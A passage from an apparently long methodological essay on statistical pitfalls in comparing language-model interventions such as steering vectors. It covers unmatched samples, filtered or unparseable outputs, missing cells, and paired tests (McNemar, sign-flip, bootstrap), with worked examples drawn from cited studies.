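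Sorting outputs into types after the fact also accounts only for the variables the researcher thought of. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* considers whether a conclusion could reverse again each time another variable is added. A researcher who has sorted prompts by difficulty might find that the winner changes after sorting them by length as well. If both arms run on the same prompts, the prompts match in difficulty, length and every other respect, including those nobody recorded.

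### Imbalance by chance

Even when both arms come from the same population, random sampling can give them different mixes. Suppose that half of all prompts are easy, and an auditor draws 20 for each arm independently. The share of easy prompts in each arm has a standard deviation of √(½ × ½ / 20), or about 11.2 percentage points. The difference between the two arms' shares has a standard deviation of √2 × 11.2 = 15.8 points. If success rates on easy and hard prompts differ by 60 points, the mix alone gives the gap between the arms' success rates a standard deviation of 0.6 × 15.8 = 9.5 points. Randomness in whether each output succeeds adds further variation.

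In the constructed example, B's true advantage was only 5 points. Two extra easy prompts in A's sample would shift the comparison by 6 points in A's favour, enough to put A, the worse method, ahead on average. A has at least two more easy prompts than B in 32 per cent of such draws.

Twenty outputs per arm is realistic when people do the labelling. Davide and Collovà's annotators, for example, labelled 25 per arm, though both arms used the same prompts.

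Chance imbalance favours each arm equally often, so it is noise, not bias. The apparent advantage it creates has a standard deviation of *d*√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *d* is the difference in success rates between the two types, *p* is the share of easy prompts in the population, and *n* is the number of outputs per arm. The standard deviation of 9.5 points falls to 3 with 200 outputs per arm and to just under 1 with 2,000. More outputs would not reduce the 36 points in the earlier example, because those arms came from populations with different mixes.

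### How much steering effects vary between inputs

The 60-point difference between types is an assumption, and mixes would matter little if interventions worked about equally well everywhere. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, nearly all about a model's behaviour or personality, with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that displayed the target behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope *steerability*. The slope is positive when the vector pushes the model towards the behaviour and negative when it pushes the model away.

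Steerability varied widely between questions. Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, meaning that steering backfired, and in several sets these made up almost half of the questions. An average over such a set depends heavily on which questions it includes. Two auditors who each drew 20 questions to test the same vector could reach quite different conclusions about how well it works.

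Some of the variation came from the layout of the questions. When they built the vectors, Tan and colleagues randomised whether the target answer was labelled A or B, and whether it was Yes or No where that applied. The models were still easier to steer towards one label than the other, and the easier label depended on the behaviour. It was B in one set of questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and A in one about self-awareness. An arm whose corrigibility questions had the target answer at B more often would therefore look stronger, and checking only that both arms covered the same topics would not reveal why.

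Ablation can have the same problem. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for a task in which a model works out who receives an object. The test sentences came in two versions, which mention the names in different orders, and the feature was involved in only one. If ablating it has no effect on the other version, its average effect in an even mixture would be half its effect in the version where it is involved. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. When looking for side effects of an intervention, Pope and colleagues take another precaution by checking whether each difference also appears in other clusters of prompts.

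More recent work tries to predict where steering will succeed. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions of the same kind on the same Llama model. A steering vector is usually an average of many differences between activations, one for each training example. Braun found steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

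*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure called linear accessibility, which is high when a concept's direction in the activations lines up with the model's output. Across 24 families of concepts, steering worked only at late layers (layer 22 in Gemma and layer 13 in OLMo), and its effect was stronger where accessibility was higher. Accessibility measured on Gemma also predicted the effect of steering on Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Some concepts therefore seem easier to steer across models, and a method tested on those will get a higher average than an equally good method tested on harder ones.

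Predictions for single outputs are less accurate. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares the steered and unsteered activations at a few of the first six tokens, over a range of layers, and trains a classifier to predict the outcome of steering. The classifier's macro-F1 (its average performance across the possible outcomes, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.68 and 0.74 for vectors built from probes. On data unlike its training data, it scored between 0.65 and 0.69. Researchers can therefore predict part of the variation, but not well enough to assume that two samples are equally steerable when a classifier rates them equally.

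Some interventions have more uniform effects across items. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) steered models towards pragmatic readings, such as taking "some" to mean "some but not all". At one fixed steering strength, most items shifted by similarly large amounts. In such a case, two arms with different items could still be compared fairly on how far each moved from its own baseline, but comparing their final rates would remain risky because the items may have had different baseline rates.

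### Scores from separate papers

Comparing a score from one paper with a score from another is an unpaired comparison, and usually nobody has measured how the two papers' mixes of examples differ. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers mostly trained and tested steering methods on their own datasets, where the methods did well. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly criticises evaluations for often covering only a few behaviours or small sets of tasks, such as sentiment, safety and personas.

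Two methods discussed by Braun and colleagues show how comparing scores from different tasks can mislead. In-context vectors did best at shifting high-level behaviour but did poorly on tasks that turn an input into a specific output, such as translation. Function vectors did well on those tasks, but when researchers used them to change a text's sentiment, the sentiment moved in the wrong direction. If one paper tested function vectors on translation and another tested them on sentiment, readers might think the second team had made a mistake. If readers compared in-context vectors' score in a sentiment paper with function vectors' score in a translation paper, they could not tell which method was better at either task.

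The decomposition doesn't help when the two methods' results come from papers with different datasets. It requires both methods' success rates on each type of cell, and the papers may have no type in common. They may also differ in judge, intervention strength or model, as in Turner and colleagues' comparison with FUDGE.

A shared benchmark solves much of this by running every method on the same concepts and prompts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* says that AXBENCH made methods easier to compare, but that its concepts come from SAE features and are often very narrow, and that its prompts are sampled rather than designed to test particular concepts. A ranking on AXBENCH is therefore fair for that mix of concepts, but it might not hold for a developer who wants to change a model's personality, because how two methods compare can depend on the concept.

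### Published cases

No published audit of model interventions appears to report a large advantage on unpaired samples and then a smaller one, or none, on matched cells. This may be partly because researchers with matched data have little reason to publish the unpaired figure. The arithmetic shows that an advantage can shrink or disappear in this way, and the steering results show that inputs vary enough to make this plausible, but neither shows how common it is.

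*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a related result, which it describes as an instance of Simpson's paradox. The researchers trained models to be less biased about one attribute and checked whether bias got worse for others. The pooled results showed no such spillover, but when the researchers separated the questions by context, they found significantly worse results in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. However, if the questions were the same before and after training, the mix did not change, so this can't be a composition difference. The pooled average would then have hidden the harm by combining it with contexts where the results improved or stayed the same.

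Yang and Wang (2026) give a closer example in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, a study of automated paper reviewing. They edited the text that a model reads and not the model itself, but the comparison has the same structure. They used two released models that predict whether a machine-learning paper will be accepted, one trained on papers submitted to the ICLR conference and the other on papers from several venues.

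To test whether the predictors detect missing evidence, Yang and Wang deleted the paragraphs that reported one result supporting a claim in the paper. As a control, they made sham deletions, which removed about the same length of background or related work. They proposed 198 deletions of each kind. Automatic checks passed 184 of the sham deletions but only 102 of the evidence deletions. Most of the rejected evidence deletions cut more than one result or left the paper incoherent. Only 93 papers had a passing deletion of each kind, so 9 evidence deletions and 91 sham deletions had no counterpart from the same paper.

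Yang and Wang warn against subtracting the average for 184 papers from the average for 102, and base their estimate on the 93 pairs. The table below shows the result of that subtraction, to illustrate how much difference it makes. The units are standard deviations of each predictor's scores across unedited papers, and the brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Predictor | Removal (102 papers) | Sham (184 papers) | Unpaired difference | Paired difference (93 papers) |
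|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | −0.046 | −0.040 | −0.006 | −0.014 (−0.051 to 0.023) |
| Several venues | −0.053 | −0.023 | −0.030 | −0.019 (−0.047 to 0.010) |

In the unpaired figures, the second predictor's penalty for lost evidence is five times the first's. In the paired figures, it is about 1.4 times the first's. The unmatched papers made the first predictor's penalty look smaller and the second's look larger, so no single correction would have fixed both. But these differences are all tiny, and both paired intervals include zero. The example shows that the two calculations give different answers on real data, not that an unpaired analysis led anyone to a false conclusion.

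Even after matching by paper, the result depended on numerical precision. Yang and Wang had planned to run the predictors in a reduced-precision number format, but later found that rounding error dominated the small changes in score. The paired difference for the ICLR predictor was −0.031 in that format and −0.014 in full precision, a change about twice as large as the one from pairing. A cell's description should therefore include numerical precision, at least when the effects are small.

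A difference in samples might also have affected the study's main result. Yang and Wang had trained a fast classifier to stand in for the two predictors. Across 1,667 papers, its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.731 for the ICLR predictor and 0.547 for the other. On which rewrites of a paragraph would raise a paper's score, the correlations were close to zero (−0.008 and −0.021 at full precision), but those came from only 198 papers, which may have been unusually hard to rank. Yang and Wang recalculated the first pair of correlations on the same 198 papers and got 0.724 and 0.479. The drop from ranking papers to ranking rewrites barely changes for the ICLR predictor. For the other it shrinks from 0.57 to 0.50, though sampling error could explain that change. The recalculation needed no new model runs because those papers had already been scored.

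## Filtered outputs and missing cells

Arms run on the same cells may still be scored on different ones. Before averaging the scores, researchers may drop outputs they can't read, send only some to human readers, pick a few to print, or exclude settings that did not work as planned. If an intervention affects which of its outputs remain, the two arms end up with different mixes of cells. Drawing different prompts for each arm would also make the mixes differ, but here the difference arises after generation and the interventions help cause it.

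### One grid, three answers

Suppose a researcher runs methods A and B on the same 100 cells, and a judge decides whether each readable output is about the target concept. All 100 of A's outputs are readable, and 50 are on target. B disrupts the model more, so only 40 of its outputs are readable, but 32 of those are on target. In those same 40 cells, 30 of A's outputs are on target.

| Outputs counted | A on target | B on target | Lead |
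|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's readable outputs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | B by 30 points |
| Cells where both outputs are readable | 30 of 40 (75%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | B by 5 points |
| All cells, with unreadable outputs as failures | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | A by 18 points |

The 30-point lead is relevant to a user who throws away the gibberish and wants to know how likely a remaining output is to be on target. It is a poor comparison of the methods, because A's average includes 60 cells in which B has no score. A was on target in only 20 of those 60 cells (33 per cent), compared with 75 per cent in the other 40. So 25 of the 30 points come from leaving cells that were hard for A out of B's average, and only 5 come from differences between the methods in the same cells.

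The 5-point lead shows which method is more often on target in the 40 cells where both leave the output readable. The comparison is matched, but the interventions determined which cells it covers. Those cells may have prompts that already lead towards the concept, or prompts on which the model is hard to disrupt. A gentler version of B would leave a different set. If the researcher added a third method and kept only the cells where all three outputs were readable, the ranking of A and B could reverse without any change to their outputs. The researcher therefore cannot assume that the lead holds for the other 60 cells.

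The third row shows how often one run of each method produces a usable, on-target output. This rate is usually what matters to someone choosing a method to deploy, but it combines meaning with fluency. A scores higher because B produces so much gibberish, even though B does slightly better in the cells where both methods' outputs are readable.

### Unreadable and unparseable outputs

An output is unparseable if the scoring program cannot extract an answer from it. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves such outputs out of its accuracy figures. In a hand check of 500 replies, 1.3 per cent were unparseable, because the model contradicted itself, buried its answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The paper excludes these failures on the grounds that the models caused them, but that is a better reason to count them as errors. The choice hardly matters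 at 1.3 per cent, but failure rates can be far higher and can differ greatly between models. On a set of easy science questions in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 98.7 per cent of replies from a EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion parameters and on 0.0 per cent from one with 9 billion.

Interventions can create a similar imbalance. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average coherence scores of 49.3 for steered outputs and about 88 for prompted ones. Discarding outputs that score below 50, as researchers often do, would probably remove many of the steered outputs but few of the prompted ones.

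Filters based on content can also remove different numbers of outputs from each arm. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model on bad advice while removing a set of directions from its activations. To check whether the model still gave bad advice on its training topic, Nadaf scored only coherent answers on that topic. The intervention changed how often the model gave such answers, and the number scored differed between the two arms by more than a factor of three. Nadaf warns that comparisons of the arms' bad-advice rates include this difference in which answers were scored.

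Leaving incoherent outputs in the total can also mislead. Nadaf also added the directions to an untrained copy of the model at increasing strengths, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent. At very high strengths few answers are coherent, so the misaligned share of all answers falls for reasons unrelated to alignment. Nadaf therefore also reports the misaligned share of coherent answers.

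The details of a filter can change a result substantially. In Nadaf's study, one set of 700 outputs had a misalignment rate of 58.3 per cent when answers close to the training topic were included and 50.4 per cent when they were excluded. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops replies with a coherence score of 50 or less, then those without a numerical alignment score. In some experiments, it drops replies that are mostly code or recipes before either step. The judge gives no alignment score to a reply it labels a refusal, so the filter also removes refusals. Since refusals are rarely misaligned, dropping them will tend to raise the reported misalignment rate, especially in an arm that refuses often.

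Refusals may also depend on the prompt. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to judge people's behaviour in some scenarios but not in very similar ones. The scenarios with missing answers were therefore not a random sample.

### A gambling study with a strict answer format

When gambling, people tend to take more risk after an unsettled loss than after a settled one. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) made a steering vector for the difference between unsettled and settled outcomes and tested whether it changed the choices of Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Each of 648 prompts asked for exactly two whole numbers, a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

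Many replies left out a number or added extra ones. At a strength of −50, which pushes towards "still open", 106 of 216 replies to prompts from Claude Sonnet had the wrong format, as did 70 of 216 for Grok and 46 of 216 for GPT-5.4. Sonnet's prompts accounted for a third of the grid but only 26 per cent of the correctly formatted replies, while GPT-5.4's accounted for 40 per cent. An average over those replies therefore gives GPT-5.4's wording more weight than the researchers intended.

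A more lenient parser keeps more cells but may extract the wrong number. Across the 478 prompts with valid readings both with steering at −50 and without steering, the average wager rose by 11.80 francs. Among replies with exactly two numbers, it rose by 7.22 francs. The median change was zero in both cases, so the choice of parser does not affect Walsh and Barkett's conclusion that the vector failed to control risk-taking.

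The paper attributes the failures to the combination of steering and prompt wording. But damage from steering would normally grow with strength, and the number of usable pairs stayed between 473 and 483 at every strength from −50 to 150. The prompts alone may account for many of the losses. Comparing failure rates on the same prompts with and without steering would show how many.

### Audits of flagged outputs

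Reading outputs is slow, so researchers may let an automatic metric choose which ones people read. Suppose two methods each produce 45 outputs about weddings in 100 cells, and the metric flags any output containing the word "wedding". Method A's outputs often describe vows and bridesmaids without using the word, which appears in only 20 of the 45. With method B, the word appears in all 45 and in another 15 outputs that mention a wedding only in passing. The auditors read the flagged outputs and confirm 20 out of 20 for A and 45 out of 60 for B. A leads by 100 per cent to 75 per cent on the share confirmed, while B leads by 45 to 20 on the number confirmed. The methods are tied, which the auditors could discover by also reading a random sample of unflagged outputs from each method.

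A related problem arises when auditors know which outputs failed. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, compared 11 models on questions about financial regulation, mostly Mexican. A search program searched official texts and found at least one sufficiently similar passage for 135 questions. AI agents then checked whether those passages contained the facts needed for the answer. The passages contained all of the facts for 98 questions, only some for 13 and none for 22. The other 2 questions were badly constructed.

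After those 37 questions were removed, 14 of the 55 comparisons between pairs of models lost statistical significance, and none gained it. For example, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Fable 5 had disagreed on 13 questions, and Fable had been right on 12. All 13 were removed, and both models answered the remaining 98 questions correctly.

Hu and colleagues removed the same questions for every model, so the comparisons stayed matched, but the removal changed the estimand. The 98 remaining questions test whether a model can use evidence that contains the answer. The other 37 mostly test what a model does when the evidence is incomplete or missing, and the models do differ in this. On 56 further questions for which the search found no passage, the models' accuracy ranged from 33.9 to 89.3 per cent. The exact cut-off also matters. If the 13 questions with partial evidence are put back, Llama-4-Maverick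 is significantly worse than Qwen3.6-27B, with 104 of 111 answers correct against Qwen's 110.

But the selection was not independent of the results. The agents could see how earlier models had answered, and they scrutinized more closely 16 questions that two of those models had both failed. They rejected 15 of the 16 and corrected the reference answer for the other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged the agents to blame the evidence whenever models failed, and no human expert has checked the labels. There is some evidence against this. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, which the researchers tested only after the audit, also answered all 98 questions correctly. And when the researchers withheld the passages, the ten models they retested got only 16 to 36 of the 98 right, so the passages clearly helped. Repeating the audit with the models' answers hidden would be a better test.

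### Best-looking examples

Papers often print a few outputs to show what an intervention does, and the most striking ones may be very unusual. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tests whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one by presenting each test item with and without the conversation history. One table lists five of the most extreme cases, in each of which GPT-4.1 Nano went from ten "no" verdicts in ten runs to ten "yes" verdicts, a change of −1.00 on Temkit's scale. The average change was −0.120 for that model and −0.054 across all 12 models. Temkit labels the cases as extremes, but a reader who saw them without the averages would greatly overestimate the effect.

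Showing each method's best output unfairly favors methods with more attempts or more variable scores. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 outputs will average about 65 and the best of 100 about 75. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 will average about 88. It is fairer to choose the cells by a fixed rule and print every arm's output from each.

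The same problem arises when researchers report each method only at its best strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead plots the intended trait against coherence for each steering method, so readers can see how much coherence is lost with each gain in the trait.

### Cells where strength matching fails

To compare two interventions at equal strength, researchers may look for a setting at which both produce the same measured effect, and exclude the cells where they can't find one. The interventions often differ most in these cells, because one of them falls short at every setting or overshoots even at the lowest. Excluding these cells makes the interventions look more interchangeable than they are.

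In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Junyi Fan (2026) matched the effect of priming with steering in only one of two experiments. Affective priming is a technique from psychology in which people write about a memory to bring on a feeling, then answer questions. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play 100 survey respondents. In one arm, the model wrote about feeling grateful or about lacking control before answering. In another, it skipped the writing, and Fan added a steering vector for that state. For gratitude, steering at a strength of about 2.7 matched the effect of writing on the model's reported feelings. For lack of control, even the lowest strength had a larger effect than writing, so nothing in the range tested matched. If Fan had reported only the gratitude experiment, readers might have concluded that steering can replace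 the writing task once its strength is tuned.

Fan compared the two arms respondent by respondent, but the number of usable pairs fell as steering became stronger:

| Steering strength | Gratitude: usable pairs | Lack of control: usable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 100 | 96 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 92 |
| 3.2 | 97 | 91 |
| 3.9 | 72 | 76 |

In the gratitude experiment, 769 of the 800 cells (96 per cent) produced usable answers, but 28 of the 31 failures occurred at the highest strength. The 72 respondents with usable answers at that strength scored 1.33 points higher for gratitude after steering than after writing, on a scale from 1 to 7.

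These 72 do not seem to have been unusually grateful to begin with. Fan's results imply that they averaged 4.86 after the writing task, compared with 4.85 for all 100. But respondents' scores after writing had a correlation of only 0.17 with their scores at the highest steering strength, so they are a poor guide to what the other 28 would have scored under strong steering.

### Counting failures and bounding their effect

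The simplest remedy is to report how many outputs each arm attempted and how many the analysis kept. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) does this for an experiment in which groups of models judged items. Of 135 original trials, 23 produced no usable data. The researchers excluded 4 more for repeated failures but then reran them successfully, which left 112 trials.

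The counts should include retries, because retries can hide failures. Fan allowed one retry per cell in the gratitude experiment and logged 880 attempts for 800 cells. So 80 first attempts failed, 49 of the retries succeeded, and the final count includes only 31 failures. *ScopeBench* (2026) applies a more permissive parser to the existing replies before querying a model again. Reparsing keeps the original sample, so it doesn't give the model another chance as a retry does.

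Another remedy is to treat failure as an outcome. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) counts steering as successful only if the output expresses the target and is also a valid piece of text. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts for sorting documents into categories and counts unparseable replies as errors. It then repeats each comparison using only the documents for which all three prompts gave a parseable reply, which is a *complete-case analysis*, like the second row of the 100-cell table. No comparison between prompts changed sign or significance, but dropping the failures raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about three points on every prompt. A comparison between models would be less reliable, because gpt-oss-20b had almost no failures, so dropping them would barely change its accuracy.

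When the scorer couldn't tell whether an output was on target, researchers can *bound* the result by giving the missing cells their worst and best possible values. In the 100-cell example, B scores 32 per cent if all 60 missing outputs were off target and 92 per cent if all were on target, so the difference between B and A lies between −18 and +42 points. B would tie with A if 18 of the 60 (30 per cent) were on target. This range is useful if the judge timed out or the parser was too strict. If the outputs are gibberish, they have no meaning to recover, and the difference is −18 points for anyone who needs usable outputs.

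The same calculation shows how much Fan's result at the highest strength, 3.9, depends on the 28 missing respondents. Across the full 100, steering would fall 0.11 points below writing if all 28 had scored 1, and 1.57 points above it if all had scored 7. At a strength of 3.2, where only 3 respondents are missing, steering would be 0.73 to 0.91 points above writing. Fan's data therefore show that steering overshoots the writing task at 3.2, but concluding the same at 3.9 requires an assumption about the missing answers.

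Even a small share of missing outputs matters if the effect is also small. Temkit could not parse 7.09 per cent of 84,088 replies, and the rate was higher without a conversation history (9.71 per cent) than with one (6.29 to 7.38 per cent). The measured effect was −0.17 standard deviations, but it could range from −0.025 to −0.32 depending on how the missing replies are filled in. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since every missing reply would have to favour the same conclusion, and the effect stays negative across the whole range. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), three of the models tested had failure rates between 4 and 6 per cent. Its main result was a correlation of 0.860, which fell only to 0.843 when missing answers were recoded unfavourably.

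## What pairing does to error bars, tests and effect sizes

Pairing the scores from a complete grid doesn't change the difference between the arms' averages, but it does change the uncertainty around that difference. With the same outputs, a 7-point lead can be significant in a paired analysis but consistent with chance in an unpaired one. Pairing can also make an effect look larger if the researcher expresses it in standard deviations.

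### The variance of a difference

Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the scores of two interventions in a randomly chosen cell, and let *n* be the number of cells per arm. The variance of an average (the square of its standard deviation) is the variance of a single score divided by *n*. If the arms use separately drawn cells, an easy draw for one arm has no effect on the other, so the variances of the two averages add up:

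unpaired variance = [Var(*s*<sub>A</sub>) + Var(*s*<sub>B</sub>)] / *n*

If the arms use the same cells, the researcher averages *n* differences instead. Squaring a difference produces a cross term, as in (*x* − *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² − 2*xy*, and the same happens with variances:

paired variance = [Var(*s*<sub>A</sub>) + Var(*s*<sub>B</sub>) − 2Cov(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>)] / *n*

The covariance, Cov, is positive when both interventions tend to score well in the same cells. The paired variance is then smaller than the unpaired variance by 2Cov/*n*. The square root of either variance is the *standard error* of the gap, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

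These formulas are old, but evaluations of language models rarely used them until recently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set them out for this field using two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 maths questions, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on 164 coding problems and by 2.7 on a multilingual maths test. Only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from noise, with a paired interval from 1.2 to 3.8. The interval for Dreadnought's lead on the coding problems runs from −1.0 to 7.2, and the interval for the multilingual test also includes zero.

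On the 5,000 maths questions, each model's score has a standard error of 0.7. Treating the scores as independent gives the gap between them a standard error of about 1.0, but accounting for their correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 0.7. In general, if both arms have the same variance and their scores have a correlation of *ρ*, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − *ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions would.

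With a correlation of zero, pairing doesn't make the estimate more precise, and in small samples it widens the interval slightly. A paired *t*-test on 10 cells has 9 degrees of freedom instead of 18, which makes the interval about 8 per cent wider. With a negative correlation, the matched comparison is noisier than one on separate samples. This could happen when a researcher compares steering towards a concept with steering away from it. If some prompts are much easier to steer than others, the first arm will score highest on the prompts where the second scores lowest. Matching the cells would still remove bias from different mixes of prompts.

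### Two hundred cells analysed both ways

In a constructed example, a judge marks each output of interventions A and B as on target or not, in the same 200 cells:

| | B on target | B off target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on target | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| A off target | 10 | 66 | 76 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

A succeeds in 62 per cent of cells and B in 55 per cent, a gap of 7 points. For a yes-or-no score with success rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.2356 for A and 0.2475 for B. The unpaired standard error is √(0.4831 / 200), or 4.9 points, and the interval runs from −2.6 to 16.6 points.

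In half of the cells, both interventions succeed. If their successes were independent, both would succeed in 0.62 × 0.55 = 34.1 per cent of cells, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.341 = 0.159. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances, 0.4831, leaves 0.1651. The paired standard error is √(0.1651 / 200), or 2.9 points, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points.

The standard error of 4.9 points would be correct if the auditor had drawn 200 separate cells for each arm. For matched data it is wrong, and it can be too large or too small. Suppose both interventions had succeeded in only 50 cells, with A alone succeeding in 74 and B alone in 60. The success rates would still be 62 and 55 per cent, and the unpaired formula would still give 4.9. But the correct standard error would be 5.8, so ignoring the pairing would make the result look more certain than it is.

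### How sampling noise limits the gain

Miller splits each score into the cell's expected score and a random remainder from token sampling. Unless the arms share a random seed, their remainders are independent, so only the expected scores contribute to the covariance.

Token sampling limits how much pairing can shrink error bars when each cell has only one output. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cells. The variance between cells is then 1/12, and token sampling adds another 1/6 on average. Even if both interventions had the same success probability in every cell, the correlation between single outputs would be only (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3. Averaging 10 outputs per cell would cut the sampling variance to 1/60 and raise the correlation to 5/6.

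Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these components for a large number of model pairs. In most tests, the variance of the difference between two models was close to the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about one half. For two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest gap that would be significant was:

- 11 points with an unpaired comparison
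- 8 points with pairing alone
- 8 points with averaging alone
- 2 to 4 points with both

Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the correlation may be different for a judge's ratings of topic or sentiment. The correlation may also be higher when both arms are versions of one model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a model is about 50 per cent accurate and a compressed version of it gives a different result on 10 per cent of questions. The correlation is then about 0.8, and ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

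Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often, because this changes the behaviour being measured. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across true-or-false questions, its average score is 67 per cent. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so its score rises to 75 per cent.

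### McNemar's test

A significance test calculates a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the interventions were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that, for paired yes-or-no outcomes, the test needs only the cells where the two arms disagree. Cells where both succeed or both fail favour neither arm.

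The 200-cell example has 34 disagreements, of which A wins 24 and B wins 10. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum, (24 − 10)² / 34 = 5.76, which gives a *p*-value of 0.016. The exact version treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and gives a *p*-value of 0.024, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 in either direction. An unpaired test on the same success rates gives 0.15.

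*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact two-sided version to compare that model with a Llama model at reducing words to their dictionary forms. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version to check whether a more efficient way of running a model reduces its accuracy. In one case, running Llama-3.1 8B with parts of its computation in 8-bit precision lowered accuracy over 25,282 questions by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19, so the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. The unpaired standard error would be 0.44, and the interval would start just below zero.

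Their results also show that the number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm, because harm depends on how unevenly those changes split between gains and losses. This version of the model differed from the original on 9.0 per cent of questions. Another 8-bit version differed on 8.7 per cent, but its gains and losses almost cancelled, leaving it 0.04 points more accurate. Even rerunning the original model with the same settings changed the result on 1.3 per cent of questions.

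The reverse mistake is to take a small net gap as proof that little has changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes an accuracy gap as what remains after changes in opposite directions cancel, and argues that claims of "negligible degradation" need an equivalence test, which passes only if the whole interval lies within a margin fixed in advance. The 200-cell interval, for example, would not support a claim that A and B are within 5 points of each other.

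Removing the ties would leave the *p*-value unchanged but raise the reported gap from 7 points to 41 (14 out of 34), which is another reason to report ties.

### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip test works for scores such as ratings from 0 to 10, which McNemar's test can't handle. If the two interventions are equally good, their labels are interchangeable within a cell, so a difference of +3 was as likely to be −3. The researcher flips the signs of the cells' differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

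Suppose six prompts give differences of +3, +2, +2, +1, +1 and −1, which add up to 8. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs. Four of them give a total of 8 or more, and another four give −8 or less, so the *p*-value is 8/64 = 0.125. If all six differences had been positive, the *p*-value would have been 2/64, or about 0.03. With five prompts, it cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the differences are.

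For yes-or-no scores, every disagreement is +1 or −1, and the sign-flip test becomes the exact McNemar test. Kübler and colleagues tried converting graded scores into wins and losses to use McNemar's test, but found that a permutation test on the original scores was better at detecting a difference.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* uses a sign-flip test to check whether steering changes the kinds of events in a story. The researchers steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from social events (changes in the relations between characters) and measured the share of each story's events that were social. They generated 100 stories per arm at each strength, using the same 100 seeds. With 100 paired differences there are too many sign patterns to list, so they drew 100,000 at random.

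The confidence intervals come from a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling its data. Each of 10,000 rounds draws 100 seeds with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All four arms' stories for a seed stay together as a block, which preserves the pairing. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting averages forms the interval. At the second-highest strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.1 points (interval 12.5 to 21.9), and steering away lowered it by 24.4 points (interval 19.8 to 28.9).

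The two methods can appear to disagree. At a quarter of that strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 5.9 points, and the interval (0.8 to 11.0) excluded zero, but the *p*-value was 0.055. This happened because the researchers corrected the *p*-values for testing two directions, but not the intervals. They used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.

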